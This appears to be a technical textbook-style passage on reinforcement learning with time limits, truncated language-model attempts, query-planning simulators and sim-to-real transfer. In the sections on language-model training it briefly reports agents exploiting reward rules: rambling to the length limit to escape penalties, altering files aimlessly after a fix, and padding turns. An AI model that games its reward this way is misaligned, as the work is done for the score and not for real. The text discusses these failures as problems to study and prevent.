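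### True endings and convenient ones

In query planning, the limit cuts short the quantity the agent is trying to predict. Many other agents collect reward during a trial, as when a simulated robot earns a point for every step it stays upright. Designers usually stop these trials after a fixed number of steps, and the agent's estimate of the last state's value then depends on how it treats the stop.

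Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two kinds of time limit that most code at the time treated alike. Sometimes the limit is part of the task, as in a football match, and no reward can be earned after time runs out. In other cases the task has no natural end, and the designer stops each trial only so that the agent can restart elsewhere and see more varied situations.

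Suppose the robot earns 1 point per step and has a discount of 0.99, meaning that each point counts 1% less than the one before. If it can stay upright indefinitely, its starting state is worth 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. If the designer stops every trial at step 10 and the learning algorithm treats the cut-off as a fall, it values the starting state at only 9.6, the sum of the first ten terms.

The correction is to add the agent's estimate of what the last state is worth. After ten steps that estimate is discounted to 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, of its full value, so the total is 9.6 + 0.904 × 100 = 100. Using a prediction in place of rewards that have not yet arrived is called *bootstrapping*. Many learning algorithms already do this at all other steps, and the error is to leave it out at the cut. With the correction, Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot on trials of only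 200 steps, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps. The method needs reasonable predictions, so the agent has to see enough of the states in which its trials stop.

When the time limit is part of the task, the agent has to observe how much time is left. One of Pardo and colleagues' examples has two states. The agent can wait in the first for no reward or jump to the second. Jumping earns 1 point, but the agent then loses 1 point for every further step and can't go back. The best policy is to jump on the last step. An agent that can't observe the time left can't learn this, so its best policy is never to jump. Similarly, when the hopping robot's task ended after 300 steps and it could observe the time left, it threw itself forward just before the end to gain distance. That policy is right for a 300-step task but bad for a robot that has to keep going.

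A timeout on a query plan is set for convenience, because the query still needs its answer. If the reward is −1 for every second of running time, treating the stop at 10 seconds as the true end gives a total of −10, which is the same mistake as recording the latency as 10 seconds. This is more dangerous than the robot's case, where losing future points makes a good policy look poor, because leaving out future penalties makes a terrible plan look acceptable. Schmee and Hahn's method is closely related to the correction for the robot, since it also fills in the missing remainder from the model's own prediction.

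### Language models that run out of room

Companies and researchers now train language models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions or software bugs. The model makes several attempts at each problem and earns a reward for each correct answer. A common algorithm, GRPO, compares each attempt's reward with the average for that problem, then makes the words of above-average attempts more likely and those of below-average attempts less likely. Every attempt has a length limit, measured in *tokens* (words or pieces of words), and agents that use tools usually also have limits on turns and running time.

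This learner gets even less information from a cut-off attempt than a query planner gets from a stopped plan, which provides a lower bound on the plan's latency. The learner's reward depends on whether its answer is correct, and an attempt cut off mid-reasoning has no answer. There is nothing to put into a Tobit term, so the designer has to penalise the attempt, discard it, or find a way to score unfinished work.

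The simplest rule counts a cut-off attempt as a failure. *DAPO* (2025), which presents a training method from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, argues that this rule penalizes sound reasoning merely for being long, which gives the model a misleading signal about the quality of its reasoning. The effect can be large because cut-off attempts are the longest ones. Suppose two of the eight attempts in a group hit the 20,000-token limit and the other six average 5,000 tokens. If every token counts equally in the update, the two cut-off attempts contribute 57% of it.

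In *ScienceIDE*, Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to repair faults in scientific simulation code, where one attempt can take dozens of turns. Under the simple rule, the reward rose at first, then collapsed to below its starting level. The model had learned to write less in each turn, to under a third of the original length. It then needed more turns, hit the turn limit more often and received more penalties, which led it to write still less. The penalty was meant to discourage failure but mostly discouraged long attempts, including those at the hardest repairs.

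*DAPO* introduced *overlong filtering*, which leaves cut-off attempts out of the update. On AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, adding it to the basic algorithm raised a model's score from 30 to 36. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025), a coding agent, was trained with *compact filtering*, which also leaves out attempts that run out of turns or exceed 20 minutes. Part of the reasoning is nearly the opposite of *DAPO*'s. A coding agent changes files as it works, so the tests can pass even if it never declares itself finished. It might fix the bug in the first ten steps and then alter files at random until time runs out. Rewarding that attempt would reinforce the random changes too. With such attempts discarded, only work the agent deliberately submitted earned a reward. In a test on a smaller model, this prevented or delayed a collapse in training.

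Filtering can also encourage rambling. Training makes a failed attempt less likely if it gives a wrong answer after 5,000 tokens, but not if it rambles until it hits the limit. Over many updates, rambling becomes more common relative to giving a wrong answer, although it is no more useful and uses more compute. Consistent with this, *VL Norm* (2025) reports that filtering produced the longest responses of the methods it compared on a number puzzle, probably because overlong responses were not penalized.

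Filtering seems to help more when the limit is tight. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) tested it at several stages of training on mathematics. At a limit of about 8,000 tokens, filtering stabilised training and improved results. At about 32,000 tokens, the model did better when cut-off attempts counted against it, and it also wrote shorter answers. This makes sense if a tight limit interrupts many attempts that were likely to succeed, while most attempts that exceed a generous limit were likely to fail anyway.

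*DAPO* also offers a gentler penalty that starts before the limit. In its experiments, the penalty is zero for answers of up to 16,384 tokens, then rises linearly to 1 at 20,480 tokens, where generation stops. It is subtracted from a reward of 1 for a correct answer or −1 for a wrong one, so a correct answer of 18,432 tokens scores 0.5 and a wrong one of the same length scores −1.5. A correct answer always scores higher than a wrong one. Adding this penalty raised the AIME score from 38 to 41, but the method already included filtering and one other change, so the penalty alone might produce a different gain. In *VL Norm*'s comparison, the soft penalty produced the shortest responses, which limited exploration, and neither it nor filtering improved results.

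### Newer rules for unfinished attempts

Several methods from 2026 are designed to avoid both bad habits. Geng and colleagues leave the words of a cut-off attempt out of the update but still count its zero reward in the group's average. Suppose two of eight attempts finish with a score of 0.6 and the other six hit a limit. If the average covered only the finished attempts, it would equal both their scores, and the model would learn nothing from the group. With the six zeros included, the average is 0.15 and both finished attempts are well above it. The model learns to do more of what led to a finished repair, and the update doesn't discourage long attempts as such.

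With this rule, the share of attempts that hit a limit fell from 39.5% to 6.6% on a plasma simulator and from 34.1% to 23.8% on an ocean model. The model's turns became slightly longer, so the drop did not come from writing less. Its average score on repairs it had not trained on rose from 0.357 to 0.857 for the plasma simulator and from 0.286 to 0.571 for the ocean model, but those tests had only 14 and 21 tasks respectively, and the model received hints about where each fault was. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026) uses the same rule for an agent that searches the web. The rule can still reinforce a careless repair. If seven attempts hit the limit and one finishes with a careless repair worth 0.2, that repair scores far above the average of 0.025.

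The strongest evidence against discarding cut-off attempts comes from *SWE-Master* (2026), another coding agent. Early in training, about 20% of its attempts ran out of tokens or turns, often because the agent kept writing and revising tests without ever submitting its work. The code left behind showed that 24.3% of these attempts had already fixed the bug, so about one in twenty of all attempts succeeded but earned no reward. When the researchers applied DeepSWE's filtering, the reward declined steadily until training collapsed. The paper attributes the different outcome to the fact that SWE-Master had already learned from many long examples and was working on harder problems, while DeepSWE started from a general model on simpler ones.

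*SWE-Master* instead submits the code as it stands when the limit arrives and runs the tests. A bug fixed and submitted on time gets a reward of 1, a bug fixed but not submitted gets 0.5, and anything else gets 0. Training remained stable with this scheme. Together AI's worry still applies, because the half reward can reinforce whatever the agent did after fixing the bug. An attempt that fixes the bug early and then repeats itself without progress still gets the highest reward in a group of four if the other three fail. After training, the agent used far more of its allowance, with many attempts lasting 120 to 140 of the 150 turns. *SWE-Master* interprets this as more thorough testing, and the share of bugs fixed rose from 57.8% to 61.4%, but some of the extra turns could equally be the habit that DeepSWE was designed to prevent.

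The reason an attempt stopped also matters. *SWE-Master* excludes attempts whose isolated test machine failed to start, since no decision by the agent caused the failure. *Long-MDR* (2026), a method for training research agents, penalises an attempt for reaching the limit only if it was also unsuccessful, so an agent is not penalised for a long search that finds the right answer. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) goes further and uses rules to detect faults in single turns. A rule can remove a faulty turn from the update, change how much it counts, or stop the attempt immediately. After such a stop, the attempt earns no reward for its outcome, but the turn that triggered the stop can be treated differently from the turns before it, so good early work need not be penalised for a later mistake. However, somebody has to write the rules or train a model to judge the turns, and an agent would learn bad habits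 from a bad rule.

*SWE-Master* adds one more measure, which is easy to implement and follows directly from Pardo and colleagues' argument. After every turn, the environment shows the agent how many turns remain. An agent that can see the limit can plan to submit before reaching it, so a penalty for overrunning punishes something the agent could have avoided. The penalty also suits this agent because the same limit applies in the final test, where it again has 150 turns to fix each bug.

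## Training in a simulator before real execution

A timeout limits how long a bad trial lasts, but the agent still has to start the trial to find out that it is bad. A *simulator* is a model that predicts the result of a trial without running it on the real system. An agent that trains in a simulator first can learn to avoid the worst actions before it runs any real trials. In *simulation-to-reality transfer*, the agent starts learning on the real system from what it learned in the simulator.

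The simulator only has to separate tolerable query plans from those that would run for hours, because the agent can learn finer distinctions from real execution. Marcus and Papaemmanouil proposed this approach for query planning in 2018. A conventional planner already contains a *cost model*, a formula that estimates how much work each plan involves so that the planner can compare plans without running them. They suggested that an agent train on these estimates, which would act as "training wheels", until it mostly picks good plans, and then switch to real latencies. Their earlier agent, ReJOIN, had used the estimates throughout training, so it depended on a well-tuned cost model.

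### Balsa's simulator

Yang and colleagues wanted a method that would also work for a new database with no mature planner, so they chose a very simple cost model. It adds up the rows in every table that a plan reads and in every join result that it produces:

for a table: *C*(*T*) = |*T*|

for a join of *T*₁ and *T*₂: *C*(*T*) = |*T*| + *C*(*T*₁) + *C*(*T*₂)

Here |*T*| is the estimated number of rows in *T* after any filters. Suppose tables A, B and C have 100, 1,000 and 10,000 rows. Joining A with B gives 200 rows, joining B with C gives 50,000, and joining all three gives 500. The query has no condition linking A directly to C, so there are two possible join orders.

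| Join order | Rows in the three tables | Rows after first join | Rows in final result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A with B, then C | 11,100 | 200 | 500 | 11,800 |
| B with C, then A | 11,100 | 50,000 | 500 | 61,600 |

The second order requires 5.2 times as much work as the first. Both read the same tables and return the same 500 rows, so the difference comes entirely from the intermediate result.

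This formula ignores how the database carries out each join. For any join order of four tables, it gives the same cost to all 27 combinations of join methods. Some may be far slower than others, but Balsa can learn that only by running them. After 25 rounds of real execution, Balsa used merge joins less than 10% of the time and had begun to prefer nested loops, mostly an efficient kind that looks up matching rows in an index.

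The size of a join result is unknown until the join has run, so the simulator needs estimates. Balsa takes these from PostgreSQL, which keeps a histogram of the values in each column and assumes that the columns are unrelated when it estimates a join. Balsa therefore uses one part of an expert planner, though it doesn't use PostgreSQL's costs or plans. Yang and colleagues argue that this part is easy to reuse, because the number of rows depends on the data, not on the software that runs the query. They used the same estimates to train Balsa for a commercial database.

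### From cost estimates to a trained network

Balsa generates its training data by *dynamic programming*, which solves a large problem by first solving smaller ones and storing the answers. For each training query, it lists the plans for every pair of tables that can be joined, combines those into plans for three tables, and continues until it has plans for the whole query. A conventional planner does the same but keeps only the best-scoring plan for each set of tables. Balsa also records the rejected plans, so its training data include plans that score poorly in the simulator.

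Each recorded plan then provides several training examples, because every partial plan inside a larger one gets the larger plan's cost as its label. In the example, joining A with B gets the label 11,800 and joining B with C gets 61,600, so the network learns to prefer joining A with B first. Joining A with B also counts as a small query of its own, with its cost of 1,300 as the label. The two labels for this join don't conflict, because the network takes both the query and the partial plan as input.

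The number of plans grows quickly with the number of tables, so Balsa skips queries with 12 or more tables at this stage. The 94 training queries from the Join Order Benchmark still produced about 516,000 examples in 7 minutes, and training the network on them took another 24 minutes on average. A round of real execution yields only about 700 partial plans. Matching the simulated data would take over 700 rounds even if no plan repeated, and Balsa runs only 500.

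Real execution starts from the weights trained in simulation. The network keeps the same structure, and only its training labels change, from estimated costs to measured seconds. After simulation, the slowest agent's plans took 5.8 times as long as PostgreSQL's, compared with 79 times without simulation. The first round therefore takes about 11 minutes at worst instead of 2.5 hours.

Switching the labels from estimated cost to latency could also cause trouble. Marcus and Papaemmanouil gave the example of an agent whose plans have estimated costs between 10 and 50 but take between 100 and 200 seconds to run. After the switch, the agent's performance seems to collapse, and it may go back to strategies it had rightly abandoned. They suggested converting latencies to the old scale, so that 150 seconds, halfway between 100 and 200, would count as 30, halfway between 10 and 50.

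*Lero* (2023) avoids the difference in scale between estimated costs and latencies by training a network to predict which of two plans is faster. It trains first on estimated costs and later on latencies, but the label is always one or zero. Balsa instead lets its predictions drift from the cost scale to the latency scale during training.

Lehmann, Sulimov and Stockinger (2023), in *Is Your Learned Query Optimizer Behaving As You Expect?*, argue that switching the training labels from costs to latencies is a serious flaw. They argue that the two differ so much in scale and spread that planners such as Balsa lose any progress from the first stage when the labels change.

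### What the simulator contributed

Yang and colleagues' experiment suggests that much of the progress made in simulation carries over to real execution. They trained Balsa with its simple simulator, with PostgreSQL's full cost model as the simulator, and with no simulator. PostgreSQL's cost model accounts for join methods and many details of how the database runs them. Agents trained on it needed 0.3 hours of real execution to match PostgreSQL on the training queries, compared with 1.4 hours for agents trained on the simple simulator and 3.8 hours for agents trained without one.

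These figures leave out the half hour spent in the simulator. With that time included, the simple simulator saved a little under two hours. By the end of training, agents with the simple simulator had mostly caught up with those that used PostgreSQL's cost model. Yang and colleagues were surprised that agents without a simulator could finish training at all, and they credit timeouts and cautious exploration.

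The larger difference appeared on queries that the agents had not trained on. Without a simulator, results on these queries were unstable, and some agents did badly despite doing well on the training queries. Yang and colleagues therefore consider training without a simulator impractical. The difference also suggests that agents trained in a simulator kept some of what they learned there after the switch to latencies, since otherwise the two groups should have ended up equally unstable.

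This comparison is between versions of Balsa, so it doesn't show how Balsa compares with PostgreSQL on new queries. When Lehmann and colleagues tested Balsa and four other learned planners under common conditions, counting planning time as well as running time, PostgreSQL outperformed them in almost all experiments. The results also depended heavily on how they split the queries between training and testing.

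### Why large errors did so little harm

PostgreSQL's estimates for this benchmark are typically wrong by a factor of about 100, and the worst by a factor of a million. Yang and colleagues made them worse by dividing them by random numbers, typically around 5, which had little effect on Balsa's plans.

Part of the explanation is that the agent only needs the simulator to rank plans in roughly the right order. Suppose the estimator in the three-table example predicts 500 rows for the join of B with C instead of 50,000. The bad join order then costs 12,100, which is still more than the 11,800 of the good one. With an estimate of 50 rows, it would cost 11,650 and look better. The agent would then learn to prefer the bad order in the simulator, and only real execution could correct it. But an agent that gets a few such cases wrong still does much better than one that picks plans at random.

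*How Good are Learned Cost Models, Really?* (Heinrich, Luthra and colleagues, 2025) also found that more accurate predictions don't necessarily lead to better choices. It compared PostgreSQL's cost model with seven learned ones. On a film database, all seven predicted running times more accurately than PostgreSQL's model, but none chose better join orders overall. On 70 queries, PostgreSQL's choices took 518 seconds and the learned models' choices took between 530 and 830. The best possible choices would have taken 446 seconds. For one query, a learned model was typically off by a factor of only 2.2, but it predicted the same time for all 120 join orders, so it was useless for choosing between them.

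When Heinrich and colleagues gave PostgreSQL's model the true row counts, its choices came within about 1% of the best possible. This suggests that the row estimates are the weak part of such a simulator and that its formula is good enough for choosing a join order.

Yang and colleagues attribute the benefit for new queries to *coverage*, the share of possible plans the agent has seen. In the simulator, the network trains on thousands of plans per query, including many the agent would never choose to run. In real execution, it trains only on the few plans the agent picks, and an untrained network can fit those closely while learning little that applies to other plans. A network that has already trained on many plans starts with rough estimates for all of them, and one real measurement can then correct its predictions for many similar plans at once.

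The test with noisier estimates fits this account, since it made the simulator less accurate without reducing the number of plans. But dividing estimates by 5 is a mild change when they are already wrong by a factor of 100. Yang and colleagues don't report a more direct test, which would vary the number of simulated plans while keeping the simulator's accuracy fixed. They say only that they believe coverage is the reason.

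### An earlier combination of the same remedies

Hilprecht, Binnig and Röhm (2020) trained a database agent with both a simulator and timeouts before Balsa did, in *Learning a Partitioning Advisor for Cloud Databases*. Each trial in their task takes even longer. Large databases often spread their tables over several machines, and the task is to decide whether to copy each table to every machine or divide it, and by which column. If customers and orders are both divided by customer number, each machine can join its own share. Otherwise, the machines may have to send large amounts of data to one another.

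An agent that learns this task from real trials has to move the data before it can run any queries. Hilprecht and colleagues give the example of an agent that needs 1,200 practice runs of 100 steps each. If moving the data and running the queries each take 20 minutes per step, training lasts about nine years.

Their agent therefore trains first in a simulator that estimates how much computation and network traffic each query would need. It then continues on a real database that holds only a sample of each table. In this second stage it explores less, starting from the rate that it would have reached halfway through simulated training. Three other measures save time:

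- The agent stores every query's running time. A query's time depends only on how the tables it uses are arranged, so the agent can reuse the stored time whenever those tables are arranged in the same way again.
- The database moves a table only when a query that has to run needs it in its new arrangement.
- The database stops a query once that query alone has made the new arrangement worse than the best one known. If all queries together take 1,000 seconds under the best arrangement, and one of them counts twice because it is frequent, its limit is 500 seconds.

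That last rule never rejects a better arrangement, because the remaining queries can only add to the total. Hilprecht and colleagues added the measures one at a time and calculated how much real training time each saved on one benchmark.

| Measures in use | Real training time |
|---|---|
| None of those below | 4,621 hours |
| Stored running times | 1,160 hours |
| Also moving tables only when necessary | 60 hours |
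| Also timeouts | 33.4 hours |
| Also training in the simulator first | 13.3 hours |

The simulator cut the remaining time by a factor of 2.5, close to Balsa's factor of 2.7 (3.8 hours versus 1.4). In both cases, other measures had already removed much of the waste, so a simulator might save more in a system without them.

Training in the simulator alone produced reasonable arrangements, which on one benchmark roughly halved the running time compared with a common rule of thumb. On another benchmark, real trials led the agent to an arrangement 20% better than the one it had found in simulation. The new arrangement scored worse than the old one in the simulator, so an agent relying only on the simulator would have kept the old one.

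Yang and colleagues acknowledge this earlier system and describe the benefit for new queries as their own addition.

### Demonstrations and logs

If a database already has a good planner, the agent can also start by learning from *demonstrations*, the plans that the planner chooses for a set of training queries. In *Neo* (2019), PostgreSQL plans each training query, the database runs the plan, and Neo's value network trains on the plan and its latency. Neo then proposes its own plans and learns from their latency. It outperformed PostgreSQL's plans in less than two hours on each of the four database systems in the experiments.

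Demonstrations have the advantage of real latencies, which reflect the join methods and hardware that Balsa's simulator ignores. But they include only one plan per query, usually a decent one. Marcus and Papaemmanouil had noticed that if the expert never uses a nested loop, for instance, the agent doesn't learn how to judge one. They expected this to do little harm, because an agent that has learned much faster plans would have no reason to try such a poor one.

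A network makes a prediction for every plan, however unfamiliar, and some of those predictions will be far too low. Heinrich and colleagues found this in their learned cost models, which had trained mostly on plans that PostgreSQL chose. One decision was whether to read a whole table or look up rows through an index, which is quick for a few rows and slow for many. About 10% of the reads in the training data used an index, and only where it helped. Many of the models therefore nearly always ranked the index as the better option, however many rows the query needed.

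Yang and colleagues compared Balsa with learning from demonstrations. Balsa's first plans were five times as fast as those of an agent trained on PostgreSQL's plans. On new queries, the demonstration-trained agents' median running time fluctuated between one and five times PostgreSQL's, and at worst they took ten times as long.

This is weaker evidence against demonstrations than it looks. Neo's code was not public, so Yang and colleagues wrote their own version, which had none of Balsa's timeouts or exploration. Any of these differences could have contributed to the later results. *Neo* reports plans that took 60% as long as PostgreSQL's on new queries from the same benchmark, although PostgreSQL was a stronger baseline in Yang and colleagues' tests because they had added indexes.

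The two papers also seem to disagree about whether an agent can start with no knowledge. Neo trained for more than three weeks without demonstrations, using a fixed timeout of, for example, 5 minutes, and never matched the quality it reached with demonstrations. Balsa without a simulator matched PostgreSQL in 3.8 hours. The methods differ in many ways, but the results also come from different tests. *Neo* measured performance on new queries, while Balsa's 3.8 hours refer to training queries. On new queries, Balsa without a simulator was unreliable too.

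*Logs* are records of queries the database has already run for its users. They take no extra effort to collect and involve no new trials, but the database's own planner chose nearly all the plans, so the logs have the same gap as demonstrations. Omitting timed-out queries widens the gap, because most of the remaining nested loops are ones that worked well.

Heinrich and colleagues reduced this bias by adding 500 simple queries and running each of them both with and without an index, with no time limit. The total running time of the models' choices then improved by up to 45%. The missing knowledge came from deliberately running bad choices, which the operator of a live system wants to avoid. A simulator can provide examples of bad choices without running them, but only if its formula rates them as bad. Balsa's simulator could not have provided these examples, because its formula leaves out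 how the database reads a table.

Recorded latencies also depend on what else the system was doing at the time. *Delta* (2025) calls past execution data unreliable for this reason, and its model predicts the noise in a plan's latency as well as the latency itself. Row counts are the same on a busy machine and an idle one, so *JoinGym* (2023) records the sizes of intermediate results in advance. An agent can then practise choosing join orders against those sizes without running any queries. Collecting the sizes took the most work in building *JoinGym*.

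| Starting point | What the agent trains on | What it can learn | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Estimated costs of thousands of plans per query, good and bad | Which plans to avoid | Anything the formula ignores, such as join methods in Balsa's case |
| Demonstrations | An expert's plan for each query, with its real latency | What a good plan looks like and how long it takes | How slow the rejected plans would have been |
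| Logs | Whatever plans the database has run, with recorded latencies | How common queries perform in normal use | Plans that nobody tried, and often those that timed out |

Yang and colleagues recommend that operators who already have an expert planner use its cost model as the simulator instead of learning from its plans. A cost model can score any number of plans, including those the expert would reject. The agents that caught up with PostgreSQL in 0.3 hours were trained on PostgreSQL's cost model.

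## When simulated learning does not carry over

Balsa's simulator was useful even though it was badly wrong about many queries, but many simulator-trained agents fail on the real system. The *sim-to-real gap* is the difference between how the simulator and the real system respond to the same actions. Some theorists use the term for the resulting loss instead. *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* (2022) defines it as the difference in value, on the real system, between the best policy and the simulator-trained one. A large difference in response does not always cause a large loss, because a simulator can be wrong about the speed of every query plan and still rank the plans correctly.

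### Where the gap comes from

The most familiar cause of failed transfer is a simulator with the wrong *dynamics*, the rules by which an action changes the state. A simulated leg might move the instant the agent commands it, while a real motor takes time to respond. *Protective Policy Transfer* (2020) describes a four-legged robot whose developers traced the gap between simulation and reality to the motors, sensor delays and other factors. They measured these effects and added them to the simulator, and the policy then worked on the real robot.

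A simulator can also leave out conditions that occur in service. For example, an agent that practises only on an idle machine gets no experience of a busy one. This problem is especially hard to fix for agents that work on computer networks. *Crossing the Cyber Divide* (2026) points out that nobody has a faithful model of how a network's users and attackers behave, and that live tests are costly and unsafe. The paper therefore studies transfer from one simulator to another as a stand-in for transfer to a live network.

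The reward can be wrong too, usually because the designer scored something easy to compute in place of what users want.

Training then makes all these errors worse, because an agent that searches for the highest score also finds the places where the simulator's scores are too high. Suppose 1,000 policies are each worth exactly 10 points, and the simulator's estimates are right on average but have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The policy that looks best will score about 13.2 in the simulator and 10 in reality. With a million policies, the best-looking one will score about 14.9 in the simulator and still be worth 10.

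### How errors add up over a long task

The *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh proved in 2002, limits how much a wrong simulator can cost. Take a task of *H* steps that pays between 0 and 1 point per step. Let *δ* be the largest share of probability that the simulator assigns to the wrong next state, over all states and actions. If a real robot has a 1% chance of falling at some step and the simulated one never falls there, *δ* is at least 0.01. When the simulator has the rewards right, any fixed policy satisfies:

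|real value − simulated value| ≤ *δH*(*H* − 1)/2

The square of *H* appears because an early mistake affects every later step. A wrong state after the first step can lose the agent up to *H* − 1 points, a wrong state after the second up to *H* − 2, and so on. These losses add up to *H*(*H* − 1)/2, and each mistake has a probability of at most *δ*.

*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that errors in the reward do less damage because their effect grows only in proportion to *H*. Balsa's simulator makes only this kind of error. In query planning, joining A with C always produces the same partial plan, so the simulator can get the cost wrong but not the next state.

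The lemma compares the same policy in two environments. An agent that picks the best policy in the simulator can lose twice as much, because the simulator may overrate the policy the agent picks and underrate the one it should have picked.

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) showed that the original formula counts some errors more than once. Over a long task, the total probability counted as misplaced by the simulator can exceed 100%. The paper replaced the right-hand side with *H* − [1 − (1 − *δ*)^*H*]/*δ* and proved that no smaller bound holds in every case. The table gives the largest possible loss under each version for an agent trained in a simulator with *δ* = 1%.

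| Steps | Highest possible reward | Original bound on the loss | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 100 | 99 | 73 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 1,800 |

The guarantee is useful for 10 steps. For 100 steps, the original bound allows the agent to lose 99 points out of 100. For 1,000 steps, both bounds exceed the total reward, so neither rules out any loss. With the original formula, guaranteeing a loss of at most 10% over 1,000 steps would require a *δ* of about one in 10,000.

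In some tasks, small errors really do this much damage. Suppose a robot earns a point per step until it falls, never falls in the simulator, and has a 1% chance of falling at each real step. The simulator predicts 1,000 points over 1,000 steps, but the robot will earn about 100 on average. The lemma explains why long tasks are risky, but it is a poor forecast of what a particular agent will lose, because many robots can recover from a slip and *δ* has to cover every state, including those the agent never visits. The survey also gives a version that averages the error over the states in the training data. This version needs an extra term for how much the new policy differs from the one that collected the data, and the error still grows with the square of the task's length.

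### A measured failure: video streaming

In *Learning in situ* (2020), Yan, Ayers and colleagues tested simulator-trained control on a service with real users. They built Puffer, a free website that streams six American television channels. Puffer sends video in chunks of about two seconds, and a controller chooses among ten versions of each. A sharper version is usually a larger file, and the picture freezes if a chunk arrives too late.

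Puffer assigned each session to one of five controllers at random, and viewers didn't know which one they had. The main comparison covered 637,189 streams over eight months of 2019, a total of 13.1 years of video.

The controller Pensieve was trained with reinforcement learning in a simulator that replays recorded network speeds. Fugu uses a neural network trained on Puffer's own traffic to predict how long a chunk will take to arrive, and a conventional planning algorithm chooses chunks based on those predictions. BBA, the simplest controller, follows a fixed rule based on how much video the player has buffered. The other two plan ahead using an average of the last five download speeds.

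| Controller | What it learned from | Time frozen | Picture quality (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fugu | Real Puffer traffic | 0.13% | 16.64 dB |
| MPC-HM | Nothing | 0.22% | 16.61 dB |
| BBA | Nothing | 0.19% | 16.56 dB |
| Pensieve | A simulator | 0.17% | 16.26 dB |
| RobustMPC-HM | Nothing | 0.12% | 16.01 dB |

Pensieve had beaten BBA and both planning controllers in its developers' own tests. On Puffer, its picture quality was worse than BBA's, and although its video froze slightly less, the difference was within the margin of error of about 15%. Fugu beat BBA on both measures.

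Pensieve also differs from Fugu in its reward, not just its training data. Its reward uses *bitrate*, the amount of data per second of video, as a proxy for picture quality. Pensieve had the second-highest bitrate of the five controllers but only the fourth-best picture quality, so part of its poor result probably comes from rewarding bitrate instead of picture quality.

A second experiment better isolates the effect of the training data. Yan and colleagues trained another copy of Fugu in an emulator, which ran the real server and real browsers over an artificial network that replayed recorded speeds. With real viewers, this copy did far worse than the ordinary Fugu and worse than every other controller in the test. Fugu's design evidently could not make up for unrepresentative training data.

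Pensieve improved after it was retrained on network speeds recorded from Puffer sessions, but it was still significantly worse than BBA and Fugu in a month-long test in early 2020 that compared 244,028 streams. More representative recordings were therefore not enough. A recording gives the speed at each moment, but on a real network the speed also depends on file size, and delays vary as other traffic comes and goes. The experiment can't separate the effect of these simulation errors from the effect of Pensieve's reward.

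Pensieve's developers had modest success with a similar controller at Facebook, described in *Real-world Video Adaptation with Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2020). In the preprint of the Puffer study, Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2019) report that it raised bitrate by 1.6%. Across 30 million streams, any change in freezing was too small to distinguish from noise.

Training directly on live traffic would also have been hard. Yan and colleagues calculate that reliably distinguishing two controllers that differ by 15% takes about two years of video. Puffer collected about 60 days of video per day, so one comparison would use all its traffic for 12 days, and reinforcement learning needs a great many comparisons. Fugu's network avoids this problem because each prediction can be checked as soon as the video chunk arrives.

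The real data also stayed useful for longer than Yan and colleagues expected. They retrained Fugu every day, but in tests that ran until January 2020 they found no benefit over versions up to 11 months old. All of these results come from one university server, and they caution that Pensieve may still work well for familiar videos on familiar networks.

### Training on many simulators at once

In *domain randomisation*, the simulator's parameters change at random between practice runs. The floor might be slippery in one run and rough in the next, so the agent has to find a policy that works on both. This helps if the real system resembles one of the simulated ones. *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* assumes that it does. But randomising parameters doesn't add a mechanism that the simulator lacks. If the simulated network never slows down for small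 files, varying the network's speed won't teach the agent about that effect.

Designers also have to choose the range. A range that is too narrow doesn't include the real system, but one that is too wide may make the agent perform much worse because it has to handle conditions that never occur. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a review of robotic manipulation, describes adaptive methods that use real runs to move the range towards the real system.

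A policy can also do well across most of the range and still be unsafe. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by comparing the randomised simulators' predictions of what will happen next. Where the predictions disagree, the method adds a penalty to the cost, so the agent learns to avoid situations that the simulators can't predict. On the project page, spikes in disagreement coincide with a robot stumbling or flipping over. But if the simulators share the same error, their predictions will agree and the method will add no penalty.

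### Moving between cheap and accurate simulators

A designer may have several simulators, some fast and crude and others slow and accurate. Cutler, Walsh and How proposed a way to combine them in *Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Fidelity Simulators* (2014). The simulators are ordered from least to most accurate, with the real system at the top, and the agent runs each trial at the lowest level where it can still learn something. When it has learned enough at one level, it moves up and uses its value estimates as optimistic first guesses. It can also move back down to explore unfamiliar states in a faster simulator. The guesses should be optimistic because the agent will try an action it overrates and correct the estimate, but may never try one it underrates.

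Hilprecht and colleagues' database agent similarly trained on cost estimates before moving to a sample of the data, but it never returned to the estimates.

An accurate simulator can also reveal a safety problem before any real trial. *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026) trained a drone's policy in a fast simulator, then ran it in a more detailed one without further training. Over 100 flights, the measure of how well the drone kept to its target speed differed by only 13.2% between the two simulators. But the average depth of its cuts into an obstacle's boundary rose from 0.1 to 18.8 millimetres, with a worst case of 97.1 millimetres. The paper suggests allowing for this by treating obstacles as larger during training.

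*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* warns that a policy can carry its skill over to the real system along with a safety assumption that no longer holds. The real drone flew ten flights, a tenth of the test cases, and hit nothing. That is encouraging, but a drone that hits something on one flight in ten would still complete ten flights without a collision 35% of the time.

### Taking exploration from the simulator

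Fine-tuning on the real system can correct a simulator's mistakes, but only if the agent tries the actions the simulator was wrong about. *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example, simplified here to a lock with two buttons and 20 steps. The real lock gives the best prize for pressing A every time. The simulator behaves identically for the first 19 steps but has the prize wrong, so the policy trained in it presses B and never gets near the prize on the real lock. An agent that pressed buttons at random would press A for the first 19 steps once in 524,288 attempts, on average.

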